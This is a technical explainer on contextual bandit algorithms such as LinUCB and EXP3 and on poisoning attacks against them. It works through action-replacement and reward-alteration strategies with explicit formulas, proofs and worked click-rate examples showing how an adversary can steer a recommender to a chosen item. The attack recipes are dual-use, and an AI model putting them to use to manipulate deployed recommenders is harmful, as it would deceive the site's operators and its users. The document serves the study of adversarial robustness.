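# Why a contextual bandit's sublinear regret guarantee does not protect it from an adversary who controls its executed actions

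## Contextual bandits, regret, and where the adversary sits

A contextual bandit is a learning algorithm that repeatedly observes a description of the situation (the context), picks one of K actions, and observes the reward of that action only. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, and much of the literature calls the actions "arms". Websites use contextual bandits to choose articles and advertisements. For the best-known algorithms, a theorem guarantees that the average reward lost per round, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero over time. The proof assumes that each observed reward came from the action the algorithm picked. An adversary who swaps the action before the environment carries it out breaks that assumption, and can steer the algorithm to an action the adversary chooses while the theorem still holds for the rewards the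 algorithm observes.

### Choosing an article for a reader

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) gives the standard example, from Yahoo's front page. When a reader arrives, the context is a vector of numbers describing the reader and the candidate articles. The action is the article the site features, and the reward is 1 if the reader clicks and 0 otherwise. An article's mean reward is therefore its click-through rate among readers of that kind. On a log of more than 33 million events, the paper's algorithm, LinUCB, got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored the context.

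The problem is hard because the learner gets feedback only on the action it picks. If the site shows a sports story and the reader ignores it, nobody finds out whether the same reader would have clicked on politics. A site that always features the article with the best record so far may get stuck with one that was lucky early on (too much exploitation), and a site that keeps experimenting wastes its readers' attention (too much exploration). The missing feedback also matters for security, because the learner receives one number per round, credits it to the action it picked, and has no second number to check it against.

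### The linear reward model and regret

Most of the theory relevant here assumes that rewards are linear in the context. The context in round t is a vector $x_t$ of d numbers, each action a has its own fixed but unknown vector $\theta_a$, and running action a produces the reward

$$r_t = \langle x_t, \theta_a \rangle + \eta_t .$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. The noise $\eta_t$ has mean zero whatever happened in earlier rounds, and large values are rare.

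Some papers instead use one shared vector $\theta$ and give each action its own features. The difference is mostly notation. *TS-UCB* (2020) describes how to convert between the two by concatenating the K action vectors into a single vector of length dK and representing action a in context x by a vector with x in the a-th block and zeros elsewhere.

Regret measures what the learner loses by not knowing the vectors in advance. If $a_t$ is the action chosen in round t, then

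$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \max_a \langle x_t, \theta_a \rangle - \langle x_t, \theta_{a_t} \rangle \Big).$$

Regret compares the mean rewards of the chosen actions with those of the best action for each context, so luck in individual clicks drops out. This is a demanding benchmark because the best action is picked separately for each context. Regret is sublinear when $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, written $R_T = o(T)$, so that $R_T/T$ goes to zero. Some authors call such an algorithm "no-regret", which is a bit misleading because total regret usually keeps growing. If regret were exactly $\sqrt{T}$, the site would lose 100 clicks over 10,000 readers and 1,000 clicks over a million, so the loss per reader would fall from 0.01 clicks to 0.001.

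A sublinear regret bound limits only the total regret, so it guarantees nothing about any particular round or reader. A type of reader who appears 1,000 times in a million rounds could get the worst article every time, and the total would still fit a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$. Regret is also measured relative to the best available article, so it can be low even when every article is dull. The bound usually holds only with probability 1 − δ, for some small δ that the designer picks, with no useful limit on the loss in the remaining cases.

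### LinUCB step by step

Most of the attacks target the algorithm LinUCB ("linear upper confidence bound"), which is still in use. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026), for example, builds on the per-action version with the 2010 scoring rule. For each action a, the algorithm keeps a d-by-d matrix $V_a$, which starts as $\lambda I$ (a positive constant times the identity matrix), and a vector $b_a$, which starts at zero. Each round goes as follows.

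1. Ridge estimate. The algorithm computes $\hat\theta_a = V_a^{-1} b_a$ for every action. This is the least-squares fit to the contexts and rewards on file for a, with a penalty that pulls the estimate towards zero while data are scarce.
2. Confidence width. For the current context it computes $w_a = \beta \sqrt{x_t^\top V_a^{-1} x_t}$. The width is small if the learner has often picked a in similar contexts and large if it has not. The multiplier β is just big enough that, with probability 1 − δ, every true mean reward lies within $w_a$ of its estimate.
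3. Optimistic choice. It picks the action with the highest score $\langle x_t, \hat\theta_a \rangle + w_a$.
4. Update. It observes $r_t$, adds $x_t x_t^\top$ to the chosen action's matrix and $r_t x_t$ to the chosen action's vector, and leaves all the other actions alone.

When there is only one context, the width for action $a$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N_a + 1}$, where $N_a$ is the number of times the learner has picked $a$ (*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, 2023). After 99 picks, the width is a tenth of what it was at the start.

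Optimism keeps regret low as long as each action's true mean lies within its width of its estimate. The chosen action has the highest score, so its score is at least the best action's score, which is at least the best action's true mean. The regret in that round is therefore at most the chosen action's score minus its true mean, which is at most $2w_{a_t}$. This means regret can be large only in a round where the estimate for the chosen action was very uncertain, and choosing that action reduces the uncertainty.

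It remains to add up the widths. Take the shared-vector version with features of length at most 1 and λ = 1. A result known as the elliptic potential lemma caps the sum of the squared widths, leaving out the factor β, at $2d\log(1+T/d)$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a bound on the sum of the widths themselves:

$$R_T \le 2\beta \sqrt{2dT \log(1 + T/d)} .$$

Since β grows roughly like $\sqrt{d \log T}$, regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) proved a bound of this order for a fixed set of actions, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* has a version that allows for changing contexts. If each action has its own vector, the same argument uses K matrices and the bound is multiplied by a further $\sqrt{K}$.

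Other sources quote the better rate $\sqrt{dT}$ for LinUCB, but Chu, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, proved it, again up to logarithmic factors, for a modified algorithm, SupLinUCB. Plain LinUCB uses past rewards to decide which data to collect next, which breaks the statistical independence their proof needs, so SupLinUCB sorts the rounds into groups within which independence holds. They also proved that no algorithm can beat the order $\sqrt{dT}$ in the worst case. The difference between the two rates hardly matters here, because both are sublinear in $T$.

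### The assumption at issue

The theorem assumes that the linear model is correct, the contexts and action vectors have bounded length, and the noise has mean zero given the past. The version in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* holds for any sequence of contexts, including one that reacts to the learner's earlier behaviour. So the guarantee still holds if an adversary chooses which readers visit the site, provided the learner observes those readers' true contexts.

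The remaining assumption is honest feedback: the chosen action produced the observed reward, and the reward reached the learner unaltered. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues do not list this separately. It sits inside their condition on the data, which in the shared-vector notation is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y_t \mid \text{past}\,] = \langle x_t, \theta_* \rangle ,$$

where $x_t$ describes the action the learner played, $y_t$ is the reward it observed, and $\theta_*$ is the true vector. This looks like a technical condition on the noise, but it also pairs each reward with an action. Suppose the learner picks the sports story and something downstream displays a gardening story instead. The expected reward is now gardening's, the learner enters it under sports, and the equation fails for the true vector. (It may still hold for some other vector, and the proof that low regret leads to capture starts from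 there.) Nothing in the four steps of LinUCB would register the swap, because the update takes $a_t$ and $r_t$ as given.

Honest feedback can fail even without an adversary. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes how a large website runs a bandit. A fast front end records the context, the chosen action and its probability under a unique ID. The click arrives later by a different route, and a separate server joins the two records. The faults the book reports from practice include business logic overriding the chosen action, with the log recording the final action instead, and the join attaching a reward to the wrong record. There is no reason to expect these accidents to favour one particular article, as an adversary's swaps do.

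Algorithms for "adversarial" rewards do not solve the problem, because "adversarial" there means that the rewards attached to the actions may follow any pattern over time. *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) lists LinUCB as unable to handle such rewards and an older algorithm, EXP4, as able to. But EXP4 also credits the reward it observes to the action it picked, even if the adversary had a different action executed.

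### Three points of attack

One round, with the places where an adversary can reach in:

```
context  -->  chosen action  -->  executed action  -->  reward  -->  update
  x_t             a_t                   e_t               r_t       (for a_t)
   ^                                     ^                 ^
context attack                 action replacement    reward attack
```

Without interference, $e_t = a_t$. Liu and Lai (2021), in *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, motivate this setting by noting that companies often run the components that choose actions, execute them and collect rewards on different machines, so anyone who can intercept the traffic between them can alter it. In their example, a restaurant might attack a recommender system to get itself recommended more often.

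A reward attack changes the reward before it reaches the learner. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who replaces the reward of every action outside a favoured set with zero-mean random noise, so those actions look worthless. It also studies context attacks, in which the adversary falsifies the description of the reader, for instance through malware that rewrites the browsing history. The learner then sees a distorted context while the reward still depends on the true one. If the adversary doubles the context vector whenever the learner is about to pick an unwanted action, the learner pairs an ordinary reward with a doubled context, and the fitted vector comes out at about half its proper size.

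Action replacement, also called "action poisoning" or "action manipulation", changes only the action, from $a_t$ to some other action $e_t$. Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, introduced it for bandits without contexts. They call it harder to carry out than a reward attack because the adversary influences the reward without controlling it. But having less control over the reward does not necessarily make the attack harder to mount. An intermediary that serves the page can swap the article without access to the click log, and the click that follows is genuine.

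Suppose that, for a certain reader, the click rates are 0.10 for sports, 0.06 for politics and 0.02 for gardening. A reward attacker can make sports appear to get no clicks at all. An adversary who replaces actions can only draw rewards that some real action yields, so by choosing replacements at random it can set the apparent click rate of sports anywhere from 0.02 to 0.10. If it runs gardening whenever the learner picks sports and leaves politics alone, politics looks like the best choice. It can't promote gardening this way, because with gardening left alone, the adversary can at most lower the other actions to a tie. To make gardening look better than it is, the adversary would have to intervene when the learner picks gardening, which is supposed to happen in nearly every round.

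The attack margin α puts a number on this room for manoeuvre. It satisfies

$$\min_a \langle x, \theta_a \rangle \le (1 - 2\alpha)\, \langle x, \theta_{\text{target}} \rangle$$

in every context x, with α between 0 and ½ and all mean rewards positive. For the reader above, with politics as the target, 0.02 is a third of 0.06, so α can be as large as ⅓. With gardening as the target, no positive α works.

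### What the adversary wants, and what it costs

The adversary wants the learner to choose a target action in almost every round, that is, in $T - o(T)$ of the $T$ rounds. An attack succeeds only if the number of attacked rounds, $A$, in which $e_t \ne a_t$, is also sublinear. Without that condition the problem would be trivial, because the adversary could execute the target in every round whatever the learner chose. A successful adversary therefore interferes rarely, and by the end the learner chooses the target on its own. Liu and Lai let the adversary observe the contexts, chosen actions and rewards, while the learner does not know the adversary is there. Their adversary is strong, meaning that it acts after seeing the chosen action, whereas a weak adversary has to commit beforehand.

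The usual measure of a reward attack is the reward corruption C, which adds up how far the adversary moved each reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, one swap moves one reward by at most 1, so C is never larger than A. It can be much smaller when the swapped actions have similar rewards.

The following symbols keep the same meaning throughout, but some of the letters differ between papers. For example, Li and colleagues use α for the multiplier written above as β.

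| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| T | number of rounds |
| K | number of actions |
| d | number of entries in the context vector |
| A | attacked rounds: how many rounds have an executed action that differs from the chosen one, or a known upper limit on that number |
| C | reward corruption: the sum over all rounds of the distance between the observed reward and the true one |
| α | attack margin: in every context, the worst action's mean reward is at most (1 − 2α) times the target's |
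| Δ | gap: the difference in mean reward between two actions, usually the best and the next best (0.04 for the reader above) |

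## How a true guarantee hands the learner to the adversary

LinUCB's regret theorem holds in every environment that meets its conditions, however the rewards are produced. An adversary who swaps actions by a fixed rule in effect builds a new environment, where picking "sports" yields the reward of whatever action the adversary runs in response. The learner gets data only from this perceived environment. If it meets the theorem's conditions, the learner will have low regret in it. If the target is also the best action there, low regret means that the learner rarely picks anything else. The attack therefore works because the theorem is true, and it needs no flaw in the algorithm.

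### The argument without contexts

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) gave an early version of this argument, for an adversary who alters rewards and a learner that observes no context. Suppose the adversary knows every action's mean reward. Whenever the learner picks an action other than the target, the adversary subtracts just enough from the reward to bring that action's mean slightly below the target's. The target is then the best action under the altered rewards, so any learner with sublinear regret picks it in all but a sublinear number of rounds. The adversary alters rewards only in those other rounds, so the total amount subtracted is also sublinear.

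The same paper also describes a cruder attack, which subtracts the same constant from the reward of every action except the target. It succeeds if and only if the constant exceeds the largest lead that any action has over the target. With a smaller constant, some action still beats the target in the transformed problem, and a good learner finds that action. So low regret helps the adversary only if the target is the best action in the perceived environment.

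For action replacement without contexts, the matching attack is to run the worst action whenever the learner picks anything but the target. Liu and Lai pointed out in 2020 that this defeats every learner with sublinear regret, as long as the target is not the worst action. Without contexts, any list of K mean rewards is a valid bandit problem, so the theorem always covers the perceived environment. With contexts and linear rewards, the adversary has to be more careful.

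### Proposition 1 and its proof

The attack that Liu and Lai designed for contextual bandits in 2021 assumes an adversary who knows the mean rewards (one who doesn't can estimate them along the way). Write $m_t$ for the target's mean reward in the current context and $w_t$ for the worst action's. If the learner picks the target, the adversary does nothing. If the learner picks any other action, the adversary runs the target with probability

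$$\epsilon_t = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,m_t - w_t}{m_t - w_t}$$

and the worst action otherwise. The learner's expected reward in such a round is

$$\epsilon_t m_t + (1-\epsilon_t)\, w_t = (1-\alpha)\, m_t .$$

Every action except the target therefore appears to be worth exactly (1 − α) times the target in every context. The attack margin α ensures that $\epsilon_t$ is at least ½, so when the learner picks another action, the adversary runs the target at least half the time.

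By Proposition 1, any contextual bandit algorithm whose regret is sublinear with probability at least 1 − δ will, with at least that probability, pick the target in $T - o(T)$ rounds and be attacked in $o(T)$ rounds.

The proof is short. In the perceived environment the target keeps its true vector $\theta_{\text{target}}$, and every other action has the vector $(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{target}}$. Mean rewards are positive by assumption, so the target is best in every context. Picking it adds nothing to the perceived regret, and picking anything else adds $\alpha m_t$. Hence

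$$\tilde R_T = \sum_{t:\; a_t \neq \text{target}} \alpha\, m_t .$$

The learner's guarantee makes the left-hand side sublinear, so the number of terms on the right must be sublinear too.

The 2021 proof ends there, but the last step needs the terms to stay away from zero. The published version, Liu and Lai (2023), in *Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, supplies the missing piece by defining γ as the target's smallest mean reward over all contexts. Each non-target choice then adds at least αγ to the perceived regret. If R(T) is the learner's guaranteed regret bound,

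$$\text{number of non-target choices} \;\le\; \frac{R(T)}{\alpha\gamma} .$$

The adversary only ever intervenes in those rounds, so A obeys the same bound.

If some readers on the news site almost never click on the target article, the learner's perceived loss from showing them another article is close to zero, so a regret bound puts almost no limit on how often the learner does this. If the target's click rate can come arbitrarily close to zero, γ is zero and the bound sets no limit.

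Liu and Lai define regret using the true vectors, but their proof uses the same symbol for regret in the perceived environment. The two quantities behave in opposite ways under the attack, so a reader of the proof needs to track which one the symbol means.

Liu and Lai also ran the attack on three quite different learners, LinUCB, linear Thompson sampling and ε-greedy, with ten actions and a million rounds. Linear Thompson sampling draws a random plausible vector for each action and picks the action that looks best under the draw. ε-greedy mostly picks the action with the best record and occasionally picks at random. On synthetic data, each learner chose the target in fewer than 1% of rounds without an attack and in more than 98% with one. On a dataset of real joke ratings, the attacked learners chose the target in between 90.8% and 97.2% of rounds. This is what one would expect if the attack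 exploits the low regret all three share rather than a peculiarity of LinUCB.

### Why the adversary mixes two actions

The adversary runs the target half the time or more instead of always running the worst action. The latter would push the other actions' apparent rewards down further, but the worst action can change from one context to the next, and the minimum of several linear functions is generally not linear.

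Suppose the context is the pair (1, z), where z is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the reader. Sports has mean reward 0.1 + 0.3z, gardening has 0.4 − 0.3z, and politics, the target, has 0.30 for everyone. Sports is the worst action for readers with z below ½, and gardening is the worst for those above. If the adversary always runs the worst action for the current reader, a learner that picks sports gets an average of 0.10 at z = 0, 0.25 at z = ½ and 0.10 at z = 1. No vector produces these averages, because they are not linear in z, so the perceived environment falls outside the class the theorem covers. A learner that has tried sports mostly on readers with low z would fit the line 0.1 + 0.3z and predict 0.40 for readers at z = 1, well above the 0.30 for politics. It would then try sports on those readers and get only 0.10 on average, so the attack might still succeed, but the theorem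 no longer guarantees it.

With the mixture, the adversary can flatten the pattern completely. The largest possible α here is 1/12, because the worst action's reward is five sixths of the target's at z = ½. The adversary runs politics with probability ⅞ when z = 0 and ½ when z = ½, so sports appears to yield 0.275 from every reader, which is a constant and therefore linear function.

The noise also has to fit the theorem. When rewards are clicks, it fits exactly, because a click that occurs with probability $m_t$ half the time and $w_t$ the other half is a click with the average probability. If the swaps don't affect which readers arrive, the attacked site's records then have the same distribution as those of an honest site whose readers really prefer politics, so no test that uses only contexts, chosen actions and rewards can tell the two sites apart. On the honest site, the learner should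 move almost all traffic to politics.

For continuous rewards, the mixture adds some noise, because the reward is sometimes centred on $m_t$ and sometimes on $w_t$. This extra noise is bounded and still averages to zero, so it changes the constants in a regret bound but not its order, as long as the learner's confidence widths allow for it. Liu and Lai's detailed analysis of LinUCB includes a separate term for this noise.

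An attack that changes over time can also take the learner outside the class of problems its guarantee covers. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, describe a learner under attack as facing "a poisoned bandit problem". When the adversary knows the mean rewards, that problem is fixed. An adversary who has to estimate them keeps revising how much to subtract, so the learner's rewards drift. Garcelon and colleagues warn that an algorithm with low regret in a fixed problem may not keep it when rewards drift. Their attack avoids drift by replacing unwanted rewards with noise whose distribution never changes.

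The per-action vectors also matter, because they let the adversary change the learner's estimate for sports without changing its estimate for politics. If all actions share one vector, lowering the estimate for one action can also lower the estimate for the target. Wang et al. show in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* that, for linear bandits with correlated actions, whether an adversary who alters rewards can succeed depends on the geometry of the actions' feature vectors.

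### A worked example

Let the context be a single number x between 1 and 2 that measures how readily a reader clicks. The click rates are 0.45x for sports, 0.25x for politics and 0.10x for gardening, so sports is the best article for every reader. The adversary's target is politics. Gardening's click rate is 0.4 times that of politics, so the attack margin is α = 0.3.

The mixing probability comes out the same for every reader:

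$$\epsilon = \frac{0.7 \times 0.25 - 0.10}{0.25 - 0.10} = \frac{0.075}{0.15} = 0.5 .$$

Whenever the learner picks sports or gardening, the adversary shows politics or gardening with equal probability. Sports and gardening therefore both appear to have a click rate of 0.175x, which is considerably better than gardening's true rate. Politics, the target, keeps its true rate of 0.25x and appears to lead by 0.075x.

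Suppose that the learner's perceived regret over a million rounds is 1,000, which is $\sqrt{T}$. The smallest mean reward of politics is γ = 0.25, at x = 1, so each non-target choice adds at least αγ = 0.075 to perceived regret. The learner can make at most 1,000/0.075 ≈ 13,333 such choices, so it picks politics in at least 986,667 rounds. Each of those rounds loses at least 0.20 clicks compared with sports, so the true regret is at least about 197,000 clicks. If readers are spread evenly between x = 1 and x = 2, it is at least about 297,000.

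The site appears to lose one click per thousand readers and to be still improving, but it actually loses at least 197 per thousand, and more data won't reduce that loss.

Gardening is the worst article for every reader in this example, so the adversary could always show gardening instead of flipping a coin. The apparent lead of politics would then be 0.15x, and the limit on non-target choices would fall to 6,667. Mixing doubles that limit here, and the adversary needs to mix only when the worst action varies between contexts.

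The learner's regret guarantee is the numerator of the bound R(T)/(αγ) on non-target choices, so a better guarantee makes the learner easier to capture. If the regret in this example were $T^{3/4}$, about 31,600, the bound would allow about 422,000 non-target choices instead of 13,333. A learner that picks uniformly at random has no sublinear guarantee, and the adversary can't capture it. Under the same rule, the adversary would have to swap the action in about half of all rounds indefinitely, and the learner would still choose politics only a third of the time. But a weak guarantee doesn't protect a learner, because it is only an upper bound on regret. An algorithm that does better in practice than its theorem guarantees is as easy to capture as one with a better theorem.

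### Three kinds of regret

Without an adversary, there is one regret. With one, the word can refer to three different sums. Write μ(x, a) for the true mean reward of action a in context x, and $\tilde\mu(x, a)$ for its mean reward in the perceived environment. Then

$$\tilde R_T = \sum_t \Big(\max_a \tilde\mu(x_t,a) - \tilde\mu(x_t,a_t)\Big) \quad \text{(perceived regret)},$$

$$R_T = \sum_t \Big(\max_a \mu(x_t,a) - \mu(x_t,a_t)\Big) \quad \text{(true regret of chosen actions)},$$

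$$R^{\text{exec}}_T = \sum_t \Big(\max_a \mu(x_t,a) - \mu(x_t,e_t)\Big) \quad \text{(true regret of executed actions)}.$$

The theorem bounds the perceived regret. The true regret of the chosen actions measures whether the learner has learned the right thing, and the true regret of the executed actions measures what the site loses. Papers on attacks differ in which true regret they use. Liu and Lai's 2021 paper defines regret through the chosen actions, but their 2020 paper subtracts the rewards received, which come from the executed actions.

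In the worked example, one round with context x adds the following expected amounts.

| The learner picks | Perceived regret | True regret of chosen action | True regret of executed action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sports (truly best) | 0.075x | 0 | 0.275x |
| Politics (target) | 0 | 0.20x | 0.20x |
| Gardening (worst) | 0.075x | 0.35x | 0.275x |

The first two rows show that picking the truly best article raises the perceived regret, while picking the target leaves it unchanged. A learner that reduces its perceived regret therefore moves away from sports.

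For a captured learner, the true regrets of the chosen and executed actions are almost equal, since they can differ only in rounds where the adversary intervenes. With a perceived regret of 1,000, they differ by fewer than 4,000 clicks in expectation, out of roughly 200,000 or more. The difference is much larger for a learner that picks sports every time. Its chosen actions have no true regret, but the adversary never lets sports run, and the executed actions lose at least 275,000 clicks in expectation over a million rounds. That is worse than the 200,000 the site would lose at x = 1 if it showed politics to everyone, as the adversary wants. Always picking sports does force the adversary to intervene in every round, rather than in a small fraction of them. But the learner's perceived regret is then at least 75,000, which violates the guarantee that a standard learner satisfies.

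### Guarantees for arbitrary reward sequences

EXP3 is the classic algorithm for adversarial rewards without contexts. (This literature uses losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards.) It keeps a weight for each action, picks at random in proportion to the weights, and after each round lowers the weight of the action it picked, by more if the loss was large or the pick was unlikely. Its expected regret against the best single action in hindsight is of order $\sqrt{T}$ for any sequence of losses that the environment fixes in advance.

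*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) shows that this stronger guarantee doesn't help. The adversary there alters losses rather than actions, leaving the loss alone when the learner picks the target and raising it to 1, the maximum, when the learner picks anything else. The learner observes only the loss of the action it picked, so running it under this attack is equivalent to running it without an attack on a different loss sequence, in which every non-target action always has a loss of 1. The guarantee applies to that sequence too, since it holds for any loss sequence.

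The rest of the proof follows Proposition 1. If the target's true loss never exceeds 1 − ρ, each non-target choice adds at least ρ to the perceived regret. If the learner's regret is at most $M T^b$, for some constant M and an exponent b below 1, the expected number of non-target choices is at most $M T^b/\rho$. The total alteration to the losses obeys the same bound, because each alteration is at most 1. Ma and Zhou remark that as b falls, the attack becomes more effective and needs to alter the losses less. They also prove that no attack that must work against every such algorithm can do better in order of magnitude. The adversary does not need to know the losses in advance or which algorithm it is facing.

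The attack was tested on EXP3 with two actions, where the target action always has a loss of 0.5 and the other always has a loss of 0. Without the attack, EXP3 picked the target in about 1.5% of a million rounds. Under attack, the results over different horizons were as follows.

| Rounds | Share of rounds in which EXP3 picks the target | Average alteration per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 81.5% | 0.19 |
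| 10,000 | 91.3% | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 96.3% | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 0.01 |

The longer EXP3 runs, the better it does by its own measure, and the more completely it belongs to the adversary.

If the target itself always has the maximum loss, raising the other losses can at best produce a tie. Ma and Zhou's general attack therefore also lowers the target's loss by a small amount that shrinks over time. Against EXP3, one good choice is to cap the target's loss in round t at $1 - t^{-1/4}$. In an experiment where the target always lost 1 and the alternative always lost 0, this made EXP3 pick the target in 92.4% of a million rounds, with an average alteration of 0.11 per round. The amount must shrink because a fixed alteration in nearly every round would make the attack's cost grow linearly, as Jun and colleagues noted. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) finds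 a related need to make the target look better when the adversary plants false records in the learner's history before it starts. If the target's mean reward is close to the lowest possible value, every attack on UCB (LinUCB without contexts) whose cost is of the lowest possible order must devote a substantial share of that cost to improving the target's apparent reward.

The equivalence also holds for action replacement if some action is worse than the target by at least ρ in every round. Whenever the learner picks a non-target action, the adversary executes that worse action instead. The learner again faces a legitimate sequence of losses, with the same limit of $M T^b/\rho$ on non-target choices.

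The extension to contexts is even better for the adversary, because a guarantee that covers more environments gives the adversary more perceived environments to choose from. EXP4, the contextual counterpart of EXP3, bounds regret against the best policy in a fixed list, for arbitrary contexts and rewards. Suppose the list includes the policy "always pick the target". Since EXP4's guarantee doesn't require linear rewards, the adversary can execute the worst action for each context without any mixing. Each non-target choice now adds at least 2αγ to perceived regret, so the expected number of such choices is at most R(T)/(2αγ), half of what Proposition 1 allows for the same R(T).

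Ma and Zhou also attacked ExpRb, a variant of EXP3 designed to withstand a fixed total of altered losses that its designer specifies in advance. When this total was set to $\sqrt{T}$, the attack in the first experiment still made ExpRb pick the target in 98.3% of a million rounds. Raising the total to $T^{0.9}$ reduced this to 63.2%, but ExpRb's regret bound grows in proportion to the specified total, so it no longer matched EXP3's $\sqrt{T}$. The attack did not stay within the specified total, so this isn't a counterexample to ExpRb's theorem.

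An adversary can control a learner that has low true regret if the gaps between actions are small. Ma and Zhou give the example of one action that always loses $1 - 1/\sqrt{T}$ and another that always loses 1. With a million rounds, the losses are 0.999 and 1 per round, and a learner that picks the second action every time has a true regret of only 1,000. If two products have equal click rates, a seller can take all the traffic without causing any regret. When the gap between the target and the best action is fixed, as in the worked example, capture forces linear true regret, so an algorithm that kept its true regret sublinear under attack would also prevent capture.

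## The attack on LinUCB, with and without knowledge of the rewards

Proposition 1 assumes an adversary who knows every action's mean reward in every context. Someone who intercepts traffic between a website's servers would probably have to learn the rewards during the attack, from the same clicks the learner receives. Liu and Lai designed attacks that do this, first for bandits without contexts and then for LinUCB, and bounded how many rounds each attack needs.

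### Finding the worst action without contexts

The learner in Liu and Lai's 2020 paper is UCB, which keeps an average reward $\hat\mu_a$ for each action and picks the action with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_a + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_a}} .$$

Here $N_a$ is the number of times the learner has picked a, and σ measures the noise in the rewards. The adversary doesn't know at first which action is the worst, so it keeps its own average $\hat\mu^0_a$ for each action, based on the $N^0_a$ rounds in which that action actually ran. When the learner picks a non-target action, the adversary computes a lower confidence bound for every action,

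$$\hat\mu^0_a - \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{N^0_a}\log\frac{\pi^2 K (N^0_a)^2}{3\delta}} ,$$

and runs the action with the smallest one. When the learner picks the target, the adversary does nothing.

This rule reverses UCB, which picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound. An action has a low lower bound either because it has yielded low rewards or because the adversary has rarely run it, so the adversary tries each action just often enough to rule it out as the worst.

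The attack works because of what Liu and Lai call an information gap. Suppose the learner picks sports, the adversary runs gardening instead, and the reader doesn't click. The learner wrongly records a zero for sports, while the adversary correctly records it for gardening. Each swap improves the adversary's estimates and corrupts the learner's. The only extra information the adversary needs is which action ran.

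If an action j beats the worst action by $\Delta_j$ on average, it can have the smallest lower bound only while its confidence width exceeds $\Delta_j/2$. By round t, the adversary has therefore run it in place of another action at most

$$\frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta_j^2}\log\frac{\pi^2 K t^2}{3\delta}$$

times. All the other swaps run the worst action, so the learner's average for every non-target action sinks towards the worst action's mean. The target's average stays honest and ends up on top.

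Write Δ for the gap between the target and the worst action, and Q for the sum of $\Delta/\Delta_j$ over all actions except the worst. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the number of attacked rounds is of order

$$\frac{K\sigma^2 \log T}{\Delta^2}\left(K + Q + \sqrt{KQ}\right).$$

The attack cost grows only logarithmically with the horizon, but quadratically with σ/Δ, the ratio of the noise to the gap. Q is large when some action is only slightly better than the worst, because the adversary then needs many rounds to tell the two apart. This part of the bound looks too pessimistic, since an action nearly as bad as the worst serves the adversary nearly as well.

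The constants in the bound matter a great deal. In the paper's main simulation, ten actions have means from 0.1 to 1.0, the target's mean is 0.2, and σ is 0.1. The full bound is then about 27,000 attacked rounds out of ten million. Clicks are much noisier relative to the gaps between articles. For click rates of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02, with politics as the target and the usual σ = ½ for clicks, the bound is about 404,000 attacked rounds out of a million. For a hundred million rounds it rises only to about 523,000, or half a percent. Because the bound grows logarithmically, the share of rounds attacked does eventually become small, but on a site like this the proof guarantees that only with far more than a million readers.

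The published version of the paper extends the attack to a set of targets, for example all the products of one seller. The adversary swaps only the actions outside the set. Liu and Lai find that the number of swaps again grows logarithmically, provided the worst action is not in the set.

### LinUCB when the adversary knows the rewards

With contexts, the adversary uses the mixture of the target and the worst action from the previous section, which makes every non-target action appear to have the vector $(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{target}}$. Liu and Lai (2021) prove that LinUCB's estimates for these actions approach this vector and give the rate.

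Let $s_a(x) = \sqrt{x^\top V_a^{-1} x}$ be LinUCB's confidence width without its multiplier β. L is the maximum length of a context and S the maximum length of an action's vector, so no mean reward exceeds LS. With high probability, for every non-target action a and every round,

$$\left| \langle x_t, \hat\theta_a \rangle - (1-\alpha)\langle x_t, \theta_{\text{target}} \rangle \right| \le (\beta + \kappa)\, s_a(x_t), \qquad \kappa = LS\sqrt{\tfrac12 \log\tfrac{2KT}{\delta}} .$$

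This is LinUCB's ordinary confidence bound with two changes. The adversary constructs the vector in the middle, and the extra term κ accounts for the adversary's random choices.

The cost bound follows from how LinUCB chooses actions. Suppose it picks a non-target action $a$ in round $t$, when the target's mean reward is $m_t$.

1. The score of a is at least the target's score. The adversary never touches the target's data, so the target's score is at least $m_t$.
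2. The score of a is its estimate plus $\beta s_a(x_t)$, which is at most $(1-\alpha)m_t + (2\beta+\kappa)s_a(x_t)$.
3. Together, these give $\alpha m_t \le (2\beta+\kappa)s_a(x_t)$. The learner can therefore pick a only while it is still quite uncertain about a in this context.
4. Each pick of a reduces that uncertainty. By the elliptic potential lemma, the squares of $s_a(x_t)$, summed over the rounds in which the learner picks a, total at most $2d\log(1+TL^2/(d\lambda))$.

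The target's mean reward is never below γ. Summing step 3 over the $N_a$ rounds in which the learner picks a, and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives

$$\alpha\gamma N_a \le (2\beta+\kappa)\sqrt{N_a \cdot 2d\log\Big(1+\frac{TL^2}{d\lambda}\Big)} .$$

Solving for $N_a$ and adding up the non-target actions gives the bound on attacked rounds, with β at its final value:

$$A \le \frac{2d(K-1)}{(\alpha\gamma)^2}\,\log\Big(1+\frac{TL^2}{d\lambda}\Big)\,(2\beta+\kappa)^2 .$$

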